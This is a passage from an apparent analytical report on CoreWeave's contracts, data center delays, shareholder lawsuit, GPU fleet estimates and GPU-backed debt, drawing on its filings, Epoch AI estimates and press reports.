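The contracts are also hard for customers to leave. Most are take-or-pay, and CoreWeave generally offers refunds only if it commits a serious breach that it fails to fix, or in cases of bankruptcy or insolvency. Customers often pay part of the price in advance. Deferred revenue, the amount CoreWeave had billed but not yet earned, was $8.2 billion at the end of 2025, or about 13% of RPO. CoreWeave had not yet billed the other 87%, and collecting it depended on customers' ability to pay.

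Working out which chips the money will buy is much harder. CoreWeave accounts for its contracts as services instead of leases, on the grounds that customers generally do not control particular machines and CoreWeave chooses which servers to use. Leases have their own disclosure rules and would not appear in RPO. CoreWeave's auditor listed this judgment among the most difficult parts of the 2025 audit. An individual order may still specify a GPU model, but CoreWeave adds all its orders together in dollars.

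The number of GPUs that a contract represents depends on the hourly price. A customer that commits $1 billion over five years could rent about 11,400 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour, or about 5,700 at $4. The more expensive chip might do more than twice as much work, so the order with fewer GPUs could provide more compute. After CoreWeave raised prices twice in the third quarter of 2026, an order would add over a third more to the backlog than an order for the same capacity a few months earlier. Some of the $32 billion that CoreWeave added to its backlog that quarter may therefore reflect higher prices instead of more chips.

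The start date is uncertain too, because some contracts begin on a fixed date and others when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. Like revenue, the backlog doesn't indicate whether customers will train new models, run existing ones or leave some capacity idle.

### The delays of late 2025

In August 2025, CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast for the year to between $5.15 billion and $5.35 billion. It expected to have more than 900 megawatts of active power by the end of December and to spend $20 billion to $23 billion on equipment and buildings. Much of that spending would come in the fourth quarter, when new sites were due to open.

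On 10 November, CoreWeave cut all of these forecasts because an outside data center developer was behind schedule. It now expected revenue of $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had also lowered its capital spending forecast to between $12 billion and $14 billion.

At the midpoint of each range, the revenue forecast fell by 3% and the spending forecast fell by 40%, or about $8.5 billion. The revenue forecast hardly changed because sites due to open late in the year would have earned little before January anyway. The drop in planned spending is therefore a much better indication of how much capacity was late.

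The delay did not show up in CoreWeave's backlog, which rose by $11.2 billion in the same quarter. Intrator said on the November call that the affected customer had accepted later delivery and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value.

Late delivery matters to anyone tracking advanced AI, even if CoreWeave eventually collects every dollar. A developer that receives its GPUs three months late gets those months back only at the end of the contract, about five years later, when newer chips will probably outperform the ones it is renting.

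The results for the year suggest that CoreWeave's revised forecast was mostly sound. Revenue was $5.13 billion, inside the new range, and active power was more than 850 megawatts. But adjusted operating income, a profit measure that excludes share-based pay and some other costs, was $666 million, below the reduced forecast of $690 million to $720 million. The spending seems to have been postponed rather than cancelled. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, said in November 2025 that capital spending would more than double in 2026, and by November 2026 the company expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion that year, according to Dina.

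Financing could cause delays as well as construction, because CoreWeave has to raise the money for the equipment. Wheatley reported in November 2026 that yields on some of its bonds had recently passed 16%. Intrator told analysts that most of the capital CoreWeave needed for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. If that money arrives late, the capacity could be late even if the buildings are finished.

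### The shareholder lawsuit

Raymond Masaitis, a shareholder, sued CoreWeave in federal court in New Jersey on 12 January 2026. He also sued Intrator, Agrawal and Brannin McBee, a co-founder. Masaitis seeks damages on behalf of everyone who bought CoreWeave's securities between 28 March and 15 December 2025. In the complaint, he accuses the company and the three executives of breaking Rule 10b-5 by overstating CoreWeave's ability to meet demand and understating the risk of relying on a single data center supplier. The dispute is about how quickly the company could turn its contracts into working capacity. Masaitis does not accuse CoreWeave of inventing contracts or inflating its backlog.

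The complaint's case depends largely on what the executives knew when they raised the revenue forecast in August 2025. It relies on a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, which reported that Core Scientific, the developer, had been disclosing delays to its CoreWeave projects since at least February, when it pushed back some construction to change the designs. In August, Core Scientific also reported bad weather at a site in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave planned to lease to OpenAI. Rain and wind had stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the work by about 60 days. The completion date moved back by several months.

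The complaint also points to the executives' changing descriptions of the problem. On the November call, Intrator said it affected "one data center", while Agrawal referred to a single data center provider. Intrator repeated the narrower version on CNBC the next day, then said it was a provider when the host, Jim Cramer, objected. One provider can be building several sites, so the provider version allowed for a much larger delay. CoreWeave's shares fell 16% on the day of the CNBC interview, to $88.30.

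The evidence that CoreWeave's sites were late is stronger than the evidence that its executives deceived anyone. Core Scientific had published some of the warnings itself, so CoreWeave can argue that investors already had the information. Intrator also told investors in August that the industry's main bottleneck was a shortage of "powered shells", data center buildings that have electricity but no servers yet. But a general warning about shortages is different from telling investors that a particular large site is behind schedule. According to the complaint, the three executives also sold more than 6.6 million shares for over $637 million during the period. Executives often arrange such sales months ahead, so the sales alone are weak evidence of deception.

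Before the suit, CoreWeave said publicly that the delay was temporary. Intrator told CNBC that there was "no revenue lost" and that no customers were leaving. He expected almost all of the late capacity to open in the first quarter of 2026 and the rest in the second. CoreWeave disclosed the suit in its 10-K, along with two derivative actions (suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf) from February 2026. It warned that such cases could be expensive.

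The case went to Judge Jamel K. Semper. In early March 2026, the court had not yet chosen a lead plaintiff, the investor who directs a class action, according to the law firm KTMC's page on the suit, *CoreWeave, Inc.* (2026). Defendants in such cases usually ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. Until the judge decides, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act generally prevents the plaintiffs from demanding internal documents. CoreWeave's construction schedules, which would show what it knew in August 2025, are therefore likely to become evidence only if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

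## How much computing power can be worked out from the filings?

Estimating how much compute CoreWeave has running requires physical quantities, because the sums in its contracts can rent very different amounts of compute. The company has published three that help: its number of data centers, its number of GPUs and the electrical power it has available. The GPU count is the closest of these to a measure of compute, but few counts are public.

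### The published figures

CoreWeave's prospectus gives the number of data centers and GPUs and the active power at the end of each year from 2022 to 2024. The business overview in the company's 10-K for 2025 adds that year's figures for data centers and power. *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gives power figures for September 2025, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) gives them for June 2026.

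| Date | Data centers | GPUs | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 3 | Over 17,000 | About 10 MW | – |
| End of 2023 | 10 | Over 53,000 | Over 70 MW | – |
| End of 2024 | 32 | Over 250,000 | Over 360 MW | About 1.3 GW |
| June 2025 | – | – | About 470 MW | About 2.3 GW |
| September 2025 | – | – | About 590 MW | 2.9 GW |
| End of 2025 | 43 | – | Over 850 MW | About 3.1 GW |
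| March 2026 | – | – | About 1 GW | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 1.5 GW | About 3.7 GW |

The rows for June 2025 and March 2026 come from subtracting the increases CoreWeave reported for the following quarters. Dashes mark gaps in the series.

The overview in the 10-K repeats the prospectus's 2023 and 2024 figures for sites and power but omits the GPU totals that accompanied them, and it gives no GPU total for 2025. CoreWeave does count its GPUs, because it uses the count to calculate its payback period, the time a GPU takes to earn back its cost. The prospectus puts this period at about 2.5 years and explains that the first step in the calculation is to divide a quarter's spending on equipment by the number of GPUs that went into service in that quarter. CoreWeave could publish the payback period without publishing that number.

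Active power is now the best public guide to the size of the fleet, but it can increase before the GPUs that will use it are running. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose by about 260 MW, almost a third of the year-end total. CoreWeave typically needs about three months to install new systems, so some of that power may not yet have been supplying working GPUs on 31 December.

Contracted power is a much weaker guide to present compute. CoreWeave generally orders systems only once a customer has signed for them, so it has probably not yet bought GPUs for much of the 2.2 GW it had secured but not switched on by June 2026. Those sites' compute will depend on which chips they use, some of which may not be on sale yet. The near-term plan is more informative. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026), the company expects to have 1.85 GW of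 active power at the end of 2026, which would mean adding 350 MW in the second half of the year, after about 650 MW in the first.

### Two estimates of the GPU count for 2025

The figures for 2024 offer two simple ways to estimate how many GPUs CoreWeave had a year later.

The first estimate uses power. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had 360 MW for 250,000 GPUs, or 1.44 kilowatts (kW) each. That is more than a GPU draws alone, because the same supply also runs processors, network switches and storage. At 1.44 kW each, the 850 MW CoreWeave had in December 2025 would support about 590,000 GPUs.

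The second estimate uses cost. CoreWeave reported about $9.1 billion of technology equipment at the end of 2024, or roughly $36,600 per GPU. A year later it reported $20.9 billion, which implies about 570,000 GPUs if the cost per GPU was unchanged. The loans that financed the chips do not affect this calculation, because CoreWeave records equipment at cost however it raised the money.

The GPU estimate depends on which accounting category is used. CoreWeave first records new systems as "construction in progress" and moves them into equipment only when they enter service. Its total property and equipment, $36.4 billion at 31 March 2026, therefore includes systems awaiting installation, as well as work on buildings. Dividing that total by $36,600 per GPU would give almost 1 million GPUs, but the active power at the same date, about 1 GW, supports only about 690,000 at the 2024 ratio of GPUs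 to power.

### Why the agreement between them is weak evidence

Both estimates for the end of 2025 multiply the 2024 count by a growth rate, so their agreement to within 4% doesn't confirm that count. Active power grew by a factor of 2.36 during 2025, and the cost of technology equipment grew by a factor of about 2.3. If the 2024 count had been 300,000, both estimates would have been about a fifth higher and would still have agreed.

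CoreWeave's technology equipment cost about the same per megawatt at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, roughly $25.4 million and $24.6 million respectively. These figures don't show how many GPUs each megawatt supports.

Earlier years provide a test of the power method. At the end of 2022, CoreWeave had about 0.6 kW of active power per GPU, probably because its early fleet included many smaller graphics cards. Applying that ratio to the 70 MW of 2023 would have given an estimate of 119,000 GPUs, more than twice the actual 53,000. Applying the 2023 ratio, 1.32 kW, to 2024 would have given about 273,000 GPUs, 9% above the 250,000 that CoreWeave reported. The method works as long as the mix of chips stays roughly the same.

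At the end of 2024, most of CoreWeave's GPUs were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. During 2025 the company installed large systems from the next generation, Blackwell, including the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 GPUs.

Blackwell chips need more power than Hopper chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, lists server power per GPU in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) as 1,275 watts for an H100 or H200 (both Hopper), 1,833 for a GB200 and 1,944 for a GB300 (both Blackwell). It adds about 14% for other computing equipment in the data center, bringing the totals to about 1.45 kW for Hopper, 2.09 kW for the GB200 and 2.22 kW for the GB300.

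If CoreWeave kept its 250,000 older GPUs and used all 490 MW it added in 2025 for GB200s, the new power would support about 235,000 chips, for a total of about 485,000 instead of 590,000.

The GPU estimate based on cost falls too, because Blackwell chips are more expensive. Epoch AI cites a report that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s worth about $15 billion by August 2024, or $37,500 each. CoreWeave's figure also covers networking and storage, so $50,000 for each new GPU is a reasonable guess. CoreWeave's technology equipment grew by about $11.8 billion in 2025. At $50,000 each, that would pay for about 235,000 GPUs, and the total would again be about 485,000.

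So the two methods also agree on a lower total, 485,000 instead of 590,000. They would agree on many other totals, as long as the cost and power draw of a GPU rise together. Choosing between the first two totals requires evidence about which chips CoreWeave installed.

### From GPUs to H100-equivalents

Even an exact GPU count would be a poor measure of compute, since one GB200 can do the work of several older chips. Researchers therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by comparing how many 8-bit operations, a common type of calculation in AI, each chip can perform per second according to its specifications. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion and the older A100 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as 1 and a GB200 as 2.53.

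Estimating CoreWeave's computing power from its active power requires assumptions about how much of that power reaches computing equipment and about the mix of chips in the fleet. CoreWeave's published figures do not settle either one. Data centers also use electricity for cooling, and their total use is often 10% to 70% above what the computers draw. But landlords often quote only the power available to the computers, so CoreWeave's figures may already exclude cooling.

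The 2024 figures of 360 MW and 250,000 GPUs give an average of 1.44 kW per GPU. If the fleet consisted only of Hopper chips and A100s, and all the power reached computing equipment, Epoch AI's power figures would imply that about 97% of the chips were Hopper. If cooling and other overheads added 20% to the equipment's power use, the average would fall to 1.2 kW and the Hopper share to 52%. Both results fit the prospectus, which describes "a majority" of CoreWeave's GPUs as Hopper, but the fleet would amount to about 246,000 H100-equivalents in the first case and 168,000 in the second.

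The table extends both cases to the end of 2025, assuming that CoreWeave kept its 2024 fleet and used the additional power for Hopper chips, GB200s or an equal split of power between the two.

| Chips added in 2025 | GPUs, no overhead | H100-equivalents, no overhead | GPUs, 20% overhead | H100-equivalents, 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Hopper | 585,000 | 585,000 | 530,000 | 450,000 |
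| Half of the power to each | 535,000 | 710,000 | 490,000 | 555,000 |
| All GB200 | 485,000 | 840,000 | 445,000 | 660,000 |

The results range from 450,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents. As the share of GB200s rises, the GPU count falls and total compute increases, because a GB200 draws about 44% more power than an H100 but does two and a half times as much work by this measure. Someone who tracked only the GPU count could therefore mistake an upgrade for slow growth.

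The top and bottom rows are both unlikely. CoreWeave deployed Blackwell systems in 2025, but it had also signed earlier contracts that were probably for Hopper chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about 1.5 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU. If CoreWeave's whole fleet had the same mix, its 850 MW would provide about 800,000 H100-equivalents without overhead, or 670,000 with it.

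CoreWeave's revenue provides a check that does not depend on the 2024 figure of 250,000 GPUs. Epoch AI used a similar method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, dividing its spending on cloud services by a price of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. CoreWeave earned about $1.6 billion in the 2,208 hours of the last quarter of 2025. At those prices, it would have been renting out an average of 290,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Active power at the end of the year was about 18% above the quarter's average, and adjusting for that growth gives a year-end estimate of 340,000 to 570,000.

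This estimate is lower than most of the results in the table. Part of the gap is probably due to capacity that had power but was not yet earning revenue. CoreWeave's revenue per megawatt of average active power fell from about $2.6 million in the third quarter of 2025 to about $2.2 million in the fourth. The estimate also uses 2024 prices, and newer chips usually make a unit of compute cheaper, which would raise the estimate. About 600,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable middle figure for the end of 2025, but the public evidence is also consistent with a fleet a quarter smaller or a third larger.

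By June 2026 the fleet would have grown to between about 1.1 million and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, assuming that all of the 650 MW CoreWeave added in the first half of the year went to GB300s and that a GB300 counts the same as a GB200. The first assumption is fairly safe, since Blackwell was Nvidia's main product at the time. But CoreWeave added almost 500 MW of that in the second quarter, so many of the chips may not have started running until later in the summer.

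H100-equivalents also describe chips' theoretical performance. CoreWeave's prospectus states that AI developers typically get 35% to 45% of the theoretical maximum from their GPUs, because chips wait for data or stop when a component fails. Based on internal tests, CoreWeave claimed that its cloud could improve on comparable systems by up to about 20%. That advantage would matter to a customer, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about which chips CoreWeave owns.

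Company-wide totals also do not show how the chips are grouped. CoreWeave's sites averaged about 20 MW at the end of 2025, but some of its facilities can grow to hundreds of megawatts, so the average does not show whether any single cluster crosses a legal threshold.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

The estimates so far start from one company's filings. Epoch AI instead starts with all the AI chips that Nvidia and other designers have sold and divides them among the buyers, using a method it published in April 2026.

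To estimate total chip sales, Epoch AI divides chip designers' reported revenue by estimated average chip prices, and also uses what companies and analysts have disclosed about volumes. It estimates that Nvidia had sold chips equal to more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's fleet would be about 3.5% to 6.5% of that, using the full range of 450,000 to 840,000 H100 equivalents.

The next step is to find the share that went to each of the largest buyers. Nvidia does not publish its customers' purchases, but in its quarterly commentary it often gives the combined share of its data center revenue from large cloud companies. This was about 50% for most of 2025. Epoch AI takes the group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, plus Meta when Nvidia uses the term "hyperscalers".

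Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent for 5.6%. Those shares are of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming chips. Data centers brought in about 88% of revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue would be about 22%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead, and estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

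Epoch AI then adjusts these shares until they fit the companies' financial reports. For 2025, the analysts' shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google added up to 37%, and Oracle's was probably below 8%. That left the four at least 5 percentage points short of the 50% that Nvidia had reported. Epoch AI raised Amazon's and Google's shares by about 2 points each and set Oracle's at 7% to 8%.

Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data center revenue rises from 11% to about 13% in 2025 because of its capital spending. At 11%, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while AI was driving that spending up, and the higher share avoids this. Capital spending is a less reliable guide to Nvidia purchases for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and for Google, which spends heavily on data centers for its own chips.

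In the last step, Epoch AI assigns Nvidia's chips to each company in proportion to these shares, with a small correction because the largest buyers pay lower prices. To measure the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, a technique known as Monte Carlo sampling, and looks at the spread of the results. This accounts for inputs that the researchers know to be uncertain, but it cannot correct mistakes in the analysts' original estimates, which are hard to check. In January 2024, for example, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's later estimate. Meta never confirmed whether it had followed the plan.

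Epoch AI uses different methods for some owners. It estimates the chips of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from the operating capacity of its data centers. For China, it relies mostly on Nvidia's revenue from chips made for that market, and it does not explicitly model smuggled chips. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they designed for themselves, though it plans to revisit this as Google begins selling its chips to outside customers.

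Epoch AI estimates Nvidia chips separately for the five hyperscalers, xAI and Chinese customers, and puts everything else in a category called "Other". CoreWeave's GPUs would fall into this category along with those of many smaller buyers, and Epoch AI does not have a comprehensive breakdown of it. CoreWeave's filings can add detail that the top-down method lacks, because their power and equipment figures are enough for a rough separate estimate of its chips.

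The dataset also assigns chips to their owners, so a GPU that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave counts toward "Other". Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft's share of the world's chips in these estimates therefore understates the compute it can use.

### How Epoch AI estimates who uses them

A separate Epoch AI dataset, from September 2026, estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have for research and for running their models. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as one of OpenAI's three main suppliers in 2026, along with Microsoft and Oracle, and as a new supplier to Anthropic that year.

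Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute depends mostly on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI says its compute tripled during 2024, from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW, and then grew to an estimated 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has to interpret these figures, much as an outsider must interpret CoreWeave's active power. It gives a 90% probability that they cover only the power for computing equipment, and 10% that they also include cooling and other overheads.

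Epoch AI then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. A longer delay means fewer Blackwell chips in the 2025 fleet and less compute per megawatt. Epoch AI converts the power into chips using the wattages given above, and the chips into H100-equivalents. It estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% chance of containing the true number, under the model) of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

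To check this, Epoch AI made a second estimate from press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided by the rental price of a GPU. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the first estimate. This agreement is better evidence than that between the two estimates of CoreWeave's GPUs, because the figures for OpenAI's power and spending come from different sources and the calculations don't share a starting count of chips. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

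The estimate for Anthropic is based on weaker evidence. Its main input is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI was describing a competitor and may have been biased, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per watt than Blackwell GPUs. Raising their assumed share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 1.11 million.

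The power and spending figures conflict more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic had about three quarters as much capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025 when measured by power, but only 42% as much when measured by reported spending over the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

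The totals also depend on which computers are counted. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and the computers that serve those customers could be counted as either the cloud company's or the AI developer's. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting, so it leaves Microsoft's service out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent services in Anthropic's. It estimates that this choice could change the totals by 10% to 25%.

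This dataset relies less on filings than the one on ownership does. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025, so the main inputs are voluntary disclosures, a leaked memo and press reports. One exception is Nvidia's 10-K for the year to January 2026, in which Nvidia reports that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI concludes that it is very likely the company Nvidia meant.

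The OpenAI estimate does not use CoreWeave's figures, because the model starts from OpenAI's total power, whoever supplies it, but the figures can be compared with it. In the first quarter of 2026, Customer B, probably OpenAI, accounted for 20% of CoreWeave's revenue and Microsoft for 45%. If customers divided the 850 MW that CoreWeave had at the start of the quarter in the same proportions, OpenAI was using about 170 MW under its own contracts, or up to about 550 MW if Microsoft passed on to OpenAI everything it rented. CoreWeave would then have provided between 9% and 29% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported.

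## What does the debt reveal?

CoreWeave buys most of its GPUs with borrowed money, and it files its main loan agreements with the SEC. Lenders who advance billions of dollars against chips want to know which chips they are financing and which customer will pay for them, so some of the agreements link a particular cluster to the company that uses it. CoreWeave's totals for power, equipment and revenue cannot show that link.

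### How a delayed draw term loan works

A CoreWeave delayed draw term loan (DDTL) begins when a customer signs a take-or-pay contract for several years of capacity. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary for the deal and may transfer the contract to it. The subsidiary signs the loan agreement, then borrows in stages as servers arrive and uses the money to buy them from CoreWeave.

The lenders take security over the shares in the subsidiary and almost everything it owns, above all the GPUs and its rights under the customer contract. The customer's payments go into an account for that deal. Under the loan agreement, that money covers operating costs and fees first, then interest and principal, and only the remainder goes to the parent. In at least four of the loans, the remainder stays in the subsidiary if there is a breach serious enough to let one side end the customer contract.

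The parent usually has to pay for some of the equipment itself. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of the agreements and found that lenders would finance between 60% and 90% of the equipment's cost. At 70%, a subsidiary that needs $1 billion of servers can borrow $700 million, and the parent has to pay the other $300 million.

CoreWeave wrote in its 10-K for 2025 that it unconditionally guaranteed all of its DDTLs. Cape Fear Advisors found that the guarantee covers only one of the two subsidiaries that borrow under DDTL 3.0. DDTL 4.0, which CoreWeave signed four weeks after filing the 10-K, has no parent guarantee.

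### The loans since 2023

CoreWeave has arranged eight of these loans, counting DDTL 2.1, which it created by amending DDTL 2.0. The table combines the 10-K figures in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* with later announcements and press reports. The interest rate on newer loans is SOFR plus a margin. SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars, was about 4% in September 2026. A dash means the table lacks that information, though it may be public.

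| Loan | Date and maximum size | Interest | Rating | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023, $2.3 billion | About 15% | – | – |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024, $7.6 billion | About 10% | Partly investment grade | – |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025, $2.6 billion | SOFR plus 4 points | – | OpenAI |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025, $3.0 billion | About 9% | – | Reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026, $8.5 billion | SOFR plus 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | A3 and A (low) | Reportedly Meta |
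| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026, $3.1 billion | – | – | Two customers, names blacked out |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026, $2.6 billion | SOFR plus 5.5 points | – | – |
| DDTL 4.5 | December 2026, $4.35 billion | SOFR plus 3 points | Investment grade | Meta |

Rates fell after 2023 partly because lenders came to know the business, but the customer's credit seems to matter more. Rating agencies class CoreWeave itself as "junk", meaning it has a substantial risk of default. Yet Moody's rated DDTL 4.0, a loan to a CoreWeave subsidiary without a parent guarantee, A3, which is well inside investment grade. That rating is hard to explain unless the customer has excellent credit. *CoreWeave* (2026), a later article by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that the company blacked out the customer's name in the filed agreement, while press reports said it was Meta. The rating fits those reports and makes OpenAI very unlikely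 to be the customer.

Borrowing costs within a single facility can differ widely from its average. DDTL 2.0 cost about 10% overall in 2025, but some of its loans carried margins of up to 13 percentage points over SOFR. Those loans lacked an investment-grade rating and covered only 60% of the equipment's cost, compared with 90% for loans that had the rating.

CoreWeave's group of lenders has also grown. The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led the early deals, and Magnetar owned a large stake in CoreWeave and had a seat on its board. DDTL 5.0 was the first GPU-backed loan that banks sold to a broad group of investors who can trade it among themselves, according to Kirkland (2026), CoreWeave's law firm on the deal.

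The newest loan closed in December 2026. According to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026), a Chinese news report, investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, which helped CoreWeave cut the loan's margin by a quarter of a percentage point. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) put the orders at over $8 billion, almost twice the loan's size. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, identified the loan as DDTL 4.5.

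### OpenAI's "Phoenix 1" order

DDTL 3.0 gives the clearest public link between a cluster and its user. CoreWeave amended the loan on 31 December 2025 and attached the amendment to its 10-K as *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). Two subsidiaries, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. V and Co. VII, borrow under the loan. The amendment ties the loan only to "Phoenix 1", the first order under CoreWeave's March 2025 agreement with OpenAI. CoreWeave transferred that order to Co. V.

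CoreWeave blacked out the other party's name in its definition of the Phoenix 1 order, but left OpenAI's name in the definition of the agreement that covers the order. Any later orders under the loan must be for "bare metal compute services for OpenAI", meaning that OpenAI rents whole physical servers. Those orders must run mainly on Dell GPU servers or other equipment that the lenders hold as security. Readers can therefore connect named subsidiaries, a brand of server and a $2.6 billion loan to OpenAI.

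The loan also allows a rough estimate of the cluster's size. If it covers 70% to 90% of the cost, the equipment costs $2.9 billion to $3.7 billion. At $50,000 per GPU, including networking and storage, that would buy about 58,000 to 74,000 GPUs. OpenAI has almost certainly ordered more than this from CoreWeave, since DDTL 2.1 reportedly finances an OpenAI contract too.

The amendment does not give the cluster's address, and "Phoenix" may be a code name rather than the city. CoreWeave agreed to send the lenders monthly construction updates from December 2025 to May 2026. Those dates roughly match when CoreWeave expected to open its delayed data centers, including one for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, according to the shareholders' complaint. Phoenix 1 could well be the Denton cluster, but no public document confirms it.

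Another clause suggests that OpenAI has about a year to pay its bills. From February 2026, the subsidiary had to pass a monthly test called the contract realization ratio, which compares what it billed or received over three months with what CoreWeave's financial model had projected. The ratio must be at least 0.85, and the parent can cover a shortfall with its own money, within limits. The formula compares bills from months 1 to 3 with cash projected for months 13 to 15, on a "net 360" basis, which in commercial use usually means the customer has 360 days to pay. If that is the meaning here, CoreWeave records revenue from this order about a year before it receives the cash.

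A second test, starting in October 2027, requires the borrowers' cash available for debt payments to be at least 1.4 times the payments due. Both tests measure money, so neither would show whether OpenAI was using the GPUs.

### From $8 billion to $47 billion

CoreWeave's total debt rose almost sixfold in the 21 months to September 2026. The table shows total debt, the part owed on delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), and, where CoreWeave has published it, active power, which measures the size of its running data centers.

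| Date | Total debt | Owed on DDTLs | DDTL share | Total debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $8.0 billion | $5.9 billion | 73% | $22 million |
| End of 2025 | $21.6 billion | $9.3 billion | 43% | $25 million |
| June 2026 | $35.1 billion | $13.6 billion | 39% | $23 million |
| September 2026 | $46.9 billion | $17.6 billion | 38% | – |

Debt and active power have grown at nearly the same pace, so total debt is a fair guide to the growth of the fleet. Debt can also rise before the chips it pays for are running. CoreWeave expects to have 1.85 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026. Its September debt was $25 million per megawatt of that expected power, the same as a year earlier. Much of the money it borrowed in the third quarter was therefore probably for equipment that would start running later in the year. Debt could easily stop tracking the fleet's growth, because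 CoreWeave can also pay for equipment with new shares or customers' advance payments.

As DDTLs make up a smaller share of CoreWeave's debt, we can learn less from the debt about who uses which chips. In the first nine months of 2026, total debt rose by $25.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but only about $8 billion of that was in the subsidiaries that hold individual deals. Another $14.5 billion came from bonds and convertible notes. CoreWeave can spend this money on any customer's equipment, on interest or on overheads, so it can't be traced to a particular cluster.

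Interest has become one of CoreWeave's largest costs. In 2025 the company paid $1.0 billion in interest and repaid $3.4 billion of principal, while its operations brought in $3.1 billion of cash. Interest then rose to $640 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone and $846 million in the third. Third-quarter interest was 23% of revenue and about four times operating income, which was $207 million. It amounted to an annual rate of a little over 8% on the average debt during the quarter.

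The principal due in 2027 also rose, from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion between June and September 2026. CoreWeave told shareholders that it had cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points during 2025, saving about $700 million a year. That saving is consistent with debt of $21.6 billion, but the growth in borrowing since then has far outweighed it.

### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

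CoreWeave's bonds give holders a claim on the parent company but no security over particular chips or contracts. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that these bonds fell for a second day on 14 October 2026 and their yields passed 15%. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. CoreWeave's shares lost about 15.5% the same day.

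The average junk bond yielded 8.41% that day, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had also been rising that month. Six months earlier, demand had been strong enough for CoreWeave to enlarge a bond sale.

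Phillips and Peck found no single cause. High inflation figures had pushed up government bond yields that morning, and investors were already nervous about how much AI companies were borrowing. Intrator wrote to staff that there would be times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". The bonds did not recover quickly. On 25 November, CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 cost about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded 17.9%, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

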